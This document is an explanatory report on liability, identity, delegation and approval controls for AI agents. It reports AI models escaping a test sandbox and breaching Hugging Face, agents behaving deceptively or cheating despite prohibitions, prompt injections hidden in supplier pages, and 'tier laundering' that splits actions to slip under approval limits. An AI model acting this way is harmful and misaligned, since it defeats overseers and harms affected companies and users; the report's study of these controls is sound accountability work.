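Some legislators have written rules specifically for machines that act without a person. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is the clearest example, because it moves responsibility for driving away from the person as soon as they stop driving.

1. The government authorises a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The official *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) give the aim as safety equal to or better than that of "careful and competent human drivers". The car does not have to be perfect. According to the *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), it drives legally if the risk that it commits a traffic infraction is acceptably low.
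2. Every authorised vehicle has a company that answers for how it drives. The law firm Shakespeare Martineau notes in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* that a public register must name this company, the "authorised self-driving entity".
3. When the self-driving feature is on, a person who sits in a position to take over is a "user-in-charge". Under section 47, that person generally commits no offence because of the way the car drives. The company can face civil sanctions instead.
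4. If the car asks the person to take over, the protection ends after a set time. The person also remains responsible for other matters, such as insuring the car.
5. If the vehicle needs no one in a position to take over, a licensed operator oversees it.

Compensation is handled separately under a 2018 Act, which makes the insurer pay people injured by an insured car that was driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim does not have to work out whether the cause was a sensor, a software update or the manufacturer's testing.

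Parliament passed the Act in May 2024 but left ministers to bring most of it into force later. The government has aimed for full implementation in the second half of 2027. The Act's effects on accidents and compensation are therefore unknown.

The arrangement would be hard to copy for office agents. A car's self-driving feature is either on or off, whereas one session with a programming agent may mix actions the user approved, actions software approved and actions nobody checked. Cars also need permission to use public roads and must carry insurance, while an online shop can start using a refund agent without either. Legislators could begin with a narrower version, such as requiring insurance and a named company for agents that move large sums of other people's money.

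### What California's AB 316 forbids

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, covers all kinds of AI but settles much less. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The ban applies to everyone involved, from the company that trained the model to the person who used it.

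The bill does not create a new right to sue. The seller still has to prove, for example, that the shop was negligent or broke its contract. The shop may still argue that something else caused the loss, that it could not have foreseen it, or that another party was more at fault. The Senate added this list of permitted arguments in September 2025, after the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system.

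AB 316 bans a defence that had not succeeded in any case known to the Senate's analysts. Baker Botts, a law firm, describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". A shop's lawyer could no longer argue that the agent acted by itself, but could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. These arguments are similar, and how much they differ depends on how precisely a court expects the shop to foresee events. The second argument also fails if the shop only had to foresee that its agent might pay the wrong amount, but AB 316 has changed little if the shop had to foresee the exact chain of tool calls.

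### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Under the directive, a court judging whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. The recitals, which explain the directive, add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. A manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after sale if the defect came from software or updates under its control. These rules are close to the opposite of Matthias's conclusion about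 learning machines.

The directive also helps claimants who lack evidence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut a presumption. In many countries it can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

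The coverage is narrow, however. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that they don't use for professional purposes. If an agent runs the heating in a block of flats and a tenant suffers hypothermia, the tenant may have a claim. A seller who loses $342 has no claim, and neither does a company whose agent deletes its business records. Discrimination and breaches of privacy don't qualify by themselves.

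In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped with some of these other harms. For fault-based claims under national law, it would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee an agreement. Victims of financial loss or discrimination by an agent therefore depend on other EU rules and the separate laws of the 27 member states.

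### Who answers for the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, the question of who answers for an agent became a practical one for the largest AI companies. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models, with looser restrictions than it puts on models for public use. Virtualization Review's *Just before Hugging Face breach AI kill switch bill was introduced* (2026) reports that the models escaped the test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw in an internal package proxy, software that passes on program components. They then broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and another unknown flaw. Hugging Face said the models had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and it found no sign that they had altered its public models or data.

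OpenAI made the models, ran them and set the task, so it was the developer, deployer and user. A court therefore does not face the uncertainty about suppliers that makes most cases involving agents difficult. Nobody at the company had ordered an attack on Hugging Face, so the dispute is about whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, dismisses talk of "rogue" systems and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It gives these reasons:

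- OpenAI knew that its models could find new flaws in networks and often behaved destructively or deceptively to complete a task.
- It deliberately omitted or removed safeguards for the experiments, and ran them in a flawed testing environment.
- It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped.
- The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of it from Hugging Face.
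- OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Saying that every major laboratory has identified the challenge may not help OpenAI in court, since it is hard to call such a widely identified risk unforeseeable.

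California's AI safety law did not cover the break-in (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Bonta instead used the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Under these laws the state, unlike a private claimant, doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended the attack or that Hugging Face lost a particular sum. The state is seeking changes to OpenAI's practices, the return of money and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, for the penalties).

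The unfair competition claim partly concerns OpenAI's own assurances that it tested models under strict control. If those were misleading, it doesn't matter how autonomous its agents were. The nuisance claim looks less certain. A public nuisance must interfere substantially and unreasonably with a right the community shares. California courts have applied this rule to companies that promoted lead paint for homes, knowing it was dangerous. A single break-in at one company is a weaker example, which may explain why the state also alleges attacks on other sites, including foreign government health databases.

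AB 316 bars OpenAI from defending against a covered claim by saying that its agents acted on their own. OpenAI can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable, so the alleged warnings before July matter more than whether the agents are called rogue.

### The missing intention in hacking law

Prosecutors would have more difficulty, because the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who "intentionally access" a computer without permission. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (October 2026). An employee who directs an agent to break into a company has the necessary intention, but one who starts a badly isolated test may not.

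An agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", according to Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him in an account of the White House's policy of relying on lawsuits instead of new rules. His warning applies most strongly to crimes that require intent. A government can still sue a company in civil court, as California has done. But the gap also affects private victims, because they can sue under the hacking law only if they show that it was violated.

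Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, rejects the idea that an agent's independence excuses its maker. Zweifel-Keegan reports that at an event on 25 September, Ferguson criticised language that makes agents sound human as an attempt to shield companies from liability. He compared agents to tools, and said people wouldn't ask what to do about a tool that had done what someone told it to do. The comparison works well for a spammer's agent, but it fits the July attack badly because OpenAI had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face. A closer comparison is a machine that injures a bystander because its owner removed the guard, and nobody would prosecute that machine either.

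Ferguson had earlier opposed action against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that the agency should not punish a developer merely because customers could misuse a general tool. The two positions are compatible because a customer chooses to write a fake review, and no customer was involved in OpenAI's experiment.

Ferguson thinks existing law should be tried before Congress adds to it. Several members of Congress disagree, and their proposals would place different burdens on claimants.

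| Proposal | When a developer would be liable |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Senate) | Its AI system causes harm through a defective design, a missing warning, a broken express warranty or unreasonable danger |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy) | It fails to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills |
| Draft CLAIM Act (Representative Lori Trahan, in the House) | Its AI causes harm, even if it took reasonable care |

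Under the *AI LEAD Act*, federal and state attorneys general and private parties could all sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. The bill would also settle whether product liability law applies to AI. The Hawley–Murphy bill addresses attacks like the one in July without requiring proof of intent, though a claimant would still have to argue about what limits were reasonable. Only Trahan's draft fully addresses harm that occurs even when everyone has been careful. Developers would object that they cannot control every use of a general model, and a strict rule would have to specify how much of the loss falls on a deployer who gave the model too much access. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also considers model developers the most important gap in liability. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the new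 Congress meets.

### Law-following AI

Under all these routes, a person or company pays after the harm. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the agent itself should also have legal duties. They do not propose that agents should own property or have rights. They compare agents to corporations, which show that legislators can create a new kind of legal actor when they need one.

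1. Agents will become able to do many things that would be illegal if a person did them.
2. A person who orders a subordinate to commit a crime may meet a refusal, partly because the subordinate also has to obey the law. An agent that is loyal only to its principal would remove that obstacle.
3. Penalties for the principal are not enough. The principal may be hard to find, unable to pay or, in government, protected from lawsuits.
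4. Language models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so engineers no longer have to translate each law into code.
5. Developers should therefore design agents to refuse illegal actions, and the law should impose duties on the agents directly. This matters most in high-stakes uses such as government, where O'Keefe and colleagues want rigorous compliance with core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

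The second premise is the most persuasive. If a corrupt official has to persuade fifty employees to destroy evidence, one of them may refuse or tell a journalist, whereas fifty copies of an obedient agent would all comply.

A common objection is that a legal duty means little if the agent cannot pay a fine or fear prison. O'Keefe and colleagues rely mainly on designing the agent to refuse illegal actions, so that there is nothing to punish. With further changes to the law, the duty could also help courts hold principals liable. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by an employee or agent, which is missing when software acts alone. If an AI agent could itself break a legal duty, a court could hold its principal liable for that breach without first finding a careless human.

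It is much less certain that developers can build such an agent. A model can understand a rule and still break it, as the models that cheated despite written prohibitions did. O'Keefe and colleagues call for technical research on this problem and want some deployments to depend on evidence that the agent follows the law. Until tests can provide that evidence, law-following is still guidance, and a deployer would be unwise to rely on it in place of spending caps or restricted access.

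A duty to obey the law is also hard to apply because laws conflict between countries, many depend on what a person intended, and lawyers disagree about difficult cases. An agent that refused every action that might be illegal would be useless for much ordinary business, but letting it act whenever it could find a legal argument would give little protection. Limiting the duty to serious and fairly clear prohibitions would reduce the problem, but would leave out many of the regulations and private-law duties that matter to a shop's customers and suppliers.

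Strict obedience to the law can also be wrong, such as when a driver needs to speed to save a bleeding passenger. The law sometimes excuses such a driver, and an agent that understood the law well would take the excuse into account. But understanding the law well does not help when the law is unjust. An agent might report dissidents because a statute requires it, when the human officials it replaced might have refused.

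## Identity, delegation and records

To hold anyone accountable for an agent's action, a court or customer must know which agent acted, for whom, with what permission and under which version of the rules. Two American industry coalitions made a similar point to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that they want durable logs and a clear distinction between what a person intended and what an agent did.

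PocketOS could work out fairly quickly what its agent had done, because it ran the agent itself and a single command did the damage. Working out what happened is much harder when a task passes between several companies' agents.

### A purchase that goes wrong

Suppose Maya tells her assistant agent to buy a kettle for no more than $60. The assistant hands the job to another company's shopping agent, which places an order through a payment service. The service charges Maya $240, and a coffee machine arrives. The link between the purchase and a responsible person can break at several points.

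1. **Maya instructs the assistant.** Her $60 limit exists only as a sentence in a chat. If the assistant's supplier deletes the chat, she can't prove what she authorised.
2. **The assistant instructs the shopping agent.** It rewrites her request as "a good kettle or something similar, about $60". It also passes on the digital key to her shopping account.
3. **The shopping agent pays.** The payment service receives a valid key and charges the saved card. Its records show that Maya bought a coffee machine, with no sign of an agent or a limit.
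4. **Maya complains two weeks later.** The shopping company has since rewritten its agent's instructions and kept only the latest version. Nobody can check whether the agent had a rule about budgets on the day of the purchase.

Each company might have a complete log of its own part of a transaction and still be unable to help a customer. For example, the AI assistant's log might have a conversation number and the payment service's log a customer number, with no record connecting the two numbers.

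The trouble with the key comes partly from OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give one online service access to their account at another, for example so that a calendar service can read an itinerary from an airline. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes a person who is present to consent and a single handover of authority. Agents often act long after the person has left, and call several services in a row. Developers who use OAuth unchanged tend to either let the agent reuse the person's own token, which makes its actions look like the person's, or give it a broad, long-lasting key. The token that PocketOS's agent found allowed far more than its purpose required.

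### Identifiers for running agents

A product name is not enough to identify which AI agent bought a coffee machine, because thousands of copies may have been running that day. A user account does not distinguish between two sessions by the same person. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each "instance", which is roughly one session with one user. The paper compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that plane's maintenance history. Instances of the same product can behave differently because users gave them different instructions or an attacker hijacked one of them.

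An ID in this scheme consists of a unique identifier and attributes, which could include the deployer's name, test results, past incidents and links to other instances. If the shopping agent starts ten copies of itself to compare prices, each copy's ID can link back to the original, so an investigator can trace the purchase to the session that began it.

Anyone who receives an ID needs to know that it is genuine and belongs to the agent that presented it. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks:

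- **Tampering:** someone changes the ID on its way to the recipient. The encryption that websites already use generally prevents this.
- **ID spoofing:** someone invents an ID and attributes it to a trusted issuer. The issuer can prevent this with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a matching public key.
- **Instance spoofing:** someone attaches a genuine ID to a different agent. A signature on the ID doesn't help, because the copied ID is still genuine. The system also has to bind the ID to the messages that the instance sends.

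Even a system that stops all three attacks depends on its issuer, which could sign an ID containing false information.

An instance ID may also identify only a piece of software. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes "identity binding", which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. A car's number plate works similarly, since passers-by can note the number without learning the owner's name. The paper points out that many online accounts identify only a pseudonym, and that agents dealing with each other have no system comparable to a user's login. Maya's assistant would therefore have had no standard way to check who was behind the shopping agent.

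### Signed permission

An ID can establish who Maya is and which agent acted, but the payment service must also check what she allowed the agent to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes carrying that permission in tokens, which are small, digitally signed documents. The method extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standard behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google".

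1. Maya logs in with an OpenID provider, a company that vouches for people's identities online. The provider issues an ID token with information about her.
2. She registers her assistant with the provider, or the assistant's supplier does so in the background. An agent-ID token identifies the assistant and can describe its abilities and limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token that authorises the assistant to act for her. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by including a digital fingerprint of each, so nobody can reuse it for another person or agent. It also gives her limits and an expiry date or a way to cancel the permission.
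4. The payment service checks the tokens before it accepts a request.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposal, includes a sample token for an email assistant. The token identifies the running instance, the model (GPT-4), the model's provider and the user who delegated the task. It lists permissions to read emails, draft emails and view a calendar, and it expires after 24 hours. A service that received the token could refuse a request to send an email, because the token doesn't list that permission.

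A delegation token would carry Maya's $60 limit to the payment service, which could refuse to pay $240 whatever the shopping agent requested. South and colleagues give a similar example about flights. They recommend that the user authorise the agent at a booking service that stores the card securely and enforces a spending limit, rather than paste card details into the agent's instructions and ask it to stick to a budget.

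The limit on price is easier to enforce than the instruction to buy a kettle. South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as files or accounts, from limits on tasks, and would rely mainly on resource limits because ordinary software can check them. A payment service can compare a $240 charge with a $60 limit, but it may have no information about what was bought, so the payment would have gone through if the shopping agent had bought a $55 toaster.

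When one agent passes a task to another, the instructions need their own check. In an example from the same paper, a project-management agent, Alice, asks an accounting agent, Bob, for financial data and passes on the user's restrictions in ordinary language. Bob replies with a precise version of those restrictions, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. Alice or the user approves this version, and the system logs it. The shopping agent could reply "one kettle, at most $60" in the same way, which would have exposed the assistant's loose wording. But if the assistant approves the reply itself, no person has checked that it matches what Maya wanted.

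South and colleagues describe a design but leave it to later work to test how reliably a model translates such restrictions. Current technology also does not yet support the longer chain. *AI Identity* found in April 2026 that no widely deployed type of token carried a chain of delegation that others could verify. Newer "on-behalf-of" methods exchange the user's token for another, so the agent does not have to impersonate the user, but a draft standard for agent identity was still at an early stage.

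### Logs that reveal alterations

Delegation tokens record what Maya permitted, and a log records what the agents did. A useful entry would contain the tool call and its result, the time, the IDs of the instance and the delegation token, and the version of the rules. But the shopping company keeps its own log, and after a complaint it has a motive to change the recorded $240 to $60.

A hash chain makes such a change detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and the same text always gives the same fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it:

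*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

where *e*ₙ is the new entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ the previous fingerprint and H the hash function. A toy version could multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the price and keep the last two digits. Starting from zero, three purchases give these results:

| Entry | True price | Fingerprint | Price after tampering | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $240 | 40 | $60 | 60 |
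| 2 | $38 | 18 | $38 | 58 |
| 3 | $12 | 38 | $12 | 18 |

If the company changes only the price, the first entry no longer matches its fingerprint. If it recalculates that fingerprint, the second entry no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. The toy function is easy to defeat because $340 gives the same result as $240. Real functions such as SHA-256 produce far longer fingerprints and make it impractical to find two texts with the same one.

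The company could still recalculate the entire chain and present a consistent false log that ends in 18. Someone outside the company, such as an auditor or the payment service, therefore has to keep a copy of the original final fingerprint, 38. They could do this without seeing the purchases. The company can also keep every version of its agent's rules and store a fingerprint of the current version in each entry. Maya's lawyer could then check that the rules the company produces in court are the ones it recorded at the time.

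A hash chain cannot reveal an action that nobody logged or an entry that was false when the company wrote it. The payment service's separate record of the $240 charge would be better for detecting either problem.

### Autonomy certificates

All these records describe a particular agent or purchase. Maya's assistant might also need information beforehand about how the shopping agent tends to behave. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", digital documents that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, on a five-level scale they define. A certificate would apply only to a specific combination of model, instructions, tools and environment.

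Feng and colleagues suggest that a government agency such as AISI, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company could issue the certificates. The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which developers write to show that a system is safe in a given setting. The issuer would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case. If the developer later changed the agent's tools, for example, it would have to renew the certificate.

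Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata. If the agent had a level 3 certificate, the assistant's developer would know to expect questions about preferences and could have the assistant forward them to Maya. A level 5 certificate would mean that nobody can correct the agent partway through a job. Certificates could also help developers combine agents. Feng and colleagues expect that a group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit them.

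The certificate would be less informative about human control, since the "user" that a level 3 shopping agent consults might be Maya's assistant rather than Maya. Renewal could also be a burden, since companies often edit their agents' instructions and even a small edit could change when an agent asks for help. The certificate would be most useful for agents that rarely change or that certifiers could quickly retest after each change.

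### NIST's work on agent standards

In February 2026, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). That month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that the project would test commercially available products in a laboratory and produce a practical guide. NIST also asked how to make agents' logs tamper-proof. The project covers agents within organisations but not untrusted agents from outside, so it might not cover the handover to Maya's shopping agent.

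The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a November talk on NIST's next steps. In a blog post based on those responses, NIST says many of the problems with agents have troubled identity systems for decades. That is encouraging, because companies can start on them without waiting for a new standard. For example, they can already issue keys with narrow permissions that expire, and in September NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting access tokens from attackers.

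In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers information up to the end of 2025, shows that little of this was standard practice. Staufer and colleagues counted how many of the 30 agents in the index had public documentation of each feature.

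| What the documentation shows | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Signs its web requests cryptographically | 1 |
| Has a published, stable label and network addresses by which websites can recognise it | 7 |
| Uses a label like that of the Chrome browser, so it resembles a human visitor | 6 |
| Gives users a detailed trace of its actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Gives users only a summary of its reasoning, without detailed traces of tool use | 6 |
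| Has a safety report about the agent itself, beyond the underlying model | 4 |
| Has had safety tests by a third party | 3 |

ChatGPT Agent was the only agent that signed its requests. A website can check the signature against a public key to confirm that the request came from that product, but the signature doesn't show whose instructions the agent was following.

Staufer and colleagues also looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, and found no public information for 135 of the 240 items. Claude Code was the only agent with all eight, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had one each. Some companies may do more than they publish, and only four gave substantive comments on their entries. But undisclosed safeguards do little to help a customer like Maya choose an agent.

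### Privacy, power and blame

A system that can find Maya after a dispute can also track her at other times. South and colleagues warn that an OpenID provider can connect an agent's activities across many services. If Maya's assistant also books her medical appointments and applies for jobs, the provider could learn intimate details of her life. The provider could reduce this risk by giving each service a different pseudonym for her. Alternatively, Maya could hold a verifiable credential, a signed document that can reveal only what a service needs to know, such as that a real person is responsible for the agent. South and colleagues expect such credentials to protect privacy better, but note that cancelling and renewing them on a large scale would take extra work.

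Agents don't need an ID for less important actions. In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, which they think are most justified when agents make financial transactions or contact people. They would still let agents without IDs use online services, though a payment company might limit how many requests such agents can make. This balance seems sensible, since people rarely have a reason to trace who ran a web search.

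Whoever issues identities gains power, because an agent that cannot get one may be unable to do business. South and colleagues suggest that model suppliers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could act as identity providers. That would be convenient for users, but in a dispute over a faulty agent, its supplier would also control some of the evidence. Competition between issuers, a right to appeal against a refusal, and copies of log fingerprints held by an independent party would limit this power.

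Identification also makes it easier for websites to block agents. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works "just like a human assistant" and need not obey the rules that websites set for automated programs. A shop has a legitimate interest in knowing whether a visitor is software, but it could use that knowledge to block agents that compare its prices with a rival's. Developers may therefore be reluctant to label their agents unless websites agree to conditions for admitting them.

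Even a perfect log would not settle who should repay Maya. It could show that she set a limit of $60, that her assistant wrote "about $60", that the shopping agent accepted a coffee machine as a substitute, and that the payment service never checked the limit. Each of the three companies could still blame the others. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane and Railway agreed on the command and the token the agent had used, but people still disagreed about who was at fault.

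Chan and colleagues accept that the person whose identity is bound to an agent may not be fully responsible for it. When an employee uses an agent, the company and the managers who review the agent's work may share responsibility. A record that names only the employee could make that person the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. Similarly, Maya's signature on a delegation token is good evidence that she authorised a purchase, but it does little to show that she could have prevented this one. A fair judgement would also require records of earlier decisions, such as who wrote the shopping agent's rules on substitutes and who decided that the payment service did not need to check spending limits.

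## Rules that require human approval

Maya would probably have refused to pay $240 for a coffee machine if anyone had asked her first. But if the assistant asked before every web search, using it would soon be more trouble than doing the shopping herself. Companies therefore try to require approval only for the actions where it matters, which they can't identify from a single autonomy level for the whole agent.

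*Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) sorts single actions into four approval tiers by their stakes (how much harm an action could do if the agent takes it by mistake) and their reversibility (how easily someone can undo the consequences). Higher stakes don't always mean lower reversibility. A large order may be easy to cancel, while a trivial public post under the user's name is hard to take back.

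The online shop could sort its refund agent's actions like this:

| Tier | What people do | The refund agent's actions | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic | Audit the log from time to time | Look up an order | It changes nothing |
| 2. Notify | Receive a message at once, with time to revoke the action | Send a standard reply, or refund up to $50 | The loss is small and the shop can repay the seller |
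| 3. Approve | Agree before the agent acts | Refund more than $50 | The loss is larger and the customer may not return the money |
| 4. Forbid | Take the action themselves, or have several people authorise it | Raise its own refund limit, or delete order records | It could disable the other controls or destroy evidence |

Bahidika's list puts all refunds in the "approve" tier by default, but in one of the paper's examples an assistant pays small refunds without human approval. Bahidika expects each deployer to adapt the tiers to its own business and to log any changes.

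The "notify" tier works only if a person can revoke the action. Bahidika places standard replies to customers in this tier, yet also calls sending an email intrinsically irreversible. The shop could solve this by holding each reply for ten minutes before sending it, much as Railway now delays deletions.

Refusing one action may also achieve little if the agent can reach the same result another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, raises this problem. If a clerk refuses a $380 refund, the agent might send the customer a $380 gift voucher. The shop should therefore put every way of giving a customer money in the same tier.

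### Harmless steps that add up

Suppose a customer asks for $380 back and the agent pays it as eight refunds of $47.50. Each is below the $50 limit, so none needs a clerk's approval. Bahidika calls this "tier laundering" and gives the example of an agent that reads a file of passwords and then sends out the contents in 25 small requests.

The steps don't have to be similar. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that sending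 it would break the user's rule.

An action budget limits how much an agent can do before a person has to renew its authority. It can limit spending, tool calls, time or changes to data. With a budget of $200 a day for each customer, the agent would have to stop after four refunds of $47.50.

Bahidika also proposes software that keeps running totals of an agent's changes, outside contacts and readings of sensitive files. It works as follows:

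1. The software looks up the ordinary tier of the next action.
2. It adds the action to the recent history and updates the totals.
3. It compares the history with known patterns of tier laundering, each of which has its own tier.
4. If a total has passed its limit, the action needs at least approval.
5. The software applies the strictest tier that any of these steps produced.

Bahidika has not tested this design. It keeps separate totals for each session, so if every customer email starts a new session, a customer who writes eight times gets eight fresh totals. The shop would do better to keep totals by customer, by seller and by day. Once a total passes its limit, the design would also require approval for every later action in the session, even looking up an order, so a busy shop might get many approval requests. Totals would not catch the invoice file either, because it went out in a single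 message. Catching it would take a matching pattern or a formal rule on sequences of actions.

### When a check is worth its cost

Asking a clerk to check an action saves money on average if

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the action is a mistake, *L* the loss from a mistake, *d* the share of mistakes that reviewers catch and *c* the cost of one review. Reversibility affects *L*, because the loss is whatever the shop can't recover. The figures in this example are invented:

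| | $40 refund | $380 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a mistake | 2% | 2% |
| Loss from a mistake | $40 | $380 |
| Share of mistakes caught | 50% | 50% |
| Average saving from a review | $0.40 | $3.80 |
| Cost of a review | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Worth reviewing? | No | Yes |

At these rates, reviews start to pay for themselves at $150, so the shop's $50 limit would be too strict. The calculation leaves out the cost of delays and of valid refunds that clerks wrongly refuse, both of which would raise that threshold. It also assumes that each mistake is separate.

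Software often repeats its mistakes. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that reorders supplies for a factory. A supplier's web page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders, each within its spending limit, at 20% above the market price before the monthly review.

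To take such repetition into account, Darapaneni and colleagues write the average cost per action as

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

where *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* is again the cost of a review, and *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, which equals *p* × *L* in the shop's case. The number *β* measures how much worse errors become when more of the other actions also go unreviewed. The first part of the formula is the cost of reviewing and the second is the harm from not reviewing. If *β* is above zero, the cost is lowest at

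*a*\* = (*c* − *h*) / (2*βh*)

as long as the result is between 0 and 1. For the $40 refunds, *h* is 2% of $40, or $0.80. With *β* at 1.5, the value that Darapaneni and colleagues use in their illustrations, *a*\* is 0.70 / 2.40, or about 0.29. The shop should then review about 71% of these refunds, although the simpler rule says to review none.

The formula leads to so much review partly because it counts no harm from reviewed actions, as if reviewers caught every mistake. If they catch only a share *d*, and each mistake they miss does the usual harm, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed becomes (*c* − *dh*) / (2*βh*). With *d* at 50%, that share is about 0.46, so the shop would review just over half of the actions. If mistakes don't spread, *β* is zero and the formula gives the same answer as the simpler rule.

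Spot checks are therefore useful even for low-stakes actions when errors repeat. If the factory had checked one order in five at random, someone would have seen the problem by the fifth bad order, on average. Spot checks would not help much with a mistake that happens once and can't be undone.

Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated these quantities for a real deployment. They rightly conclude, more broadly, that an organisation needs a separate answer for each class of action and that the law may require a person for some decisions regardless of cost. The amount of review needed also depends on how easily someone can tell which actions are doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other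 29.6%.

A check can also save time. In a controlled experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work partway through cut the time to finish a task by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred this to checking only at the end. If an agent books the wrong flight, the mistake is quicker to fix before the agent has also booked the hotel.

### Bahidika's pilot on past incidents

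Bahidika tried out the tiers on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm since 1983 involving all kinds of AI. Annotators had already coded 177 of the incidents for level of harm and system autonomy. Bahidika used a fixed table to turn each pair of codes into a tier.

| Tier | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 121 | 68% |
| Notify | 9 | 5% |
| Approve | 6 | 3% |
| Forbid | 41 | 23% |

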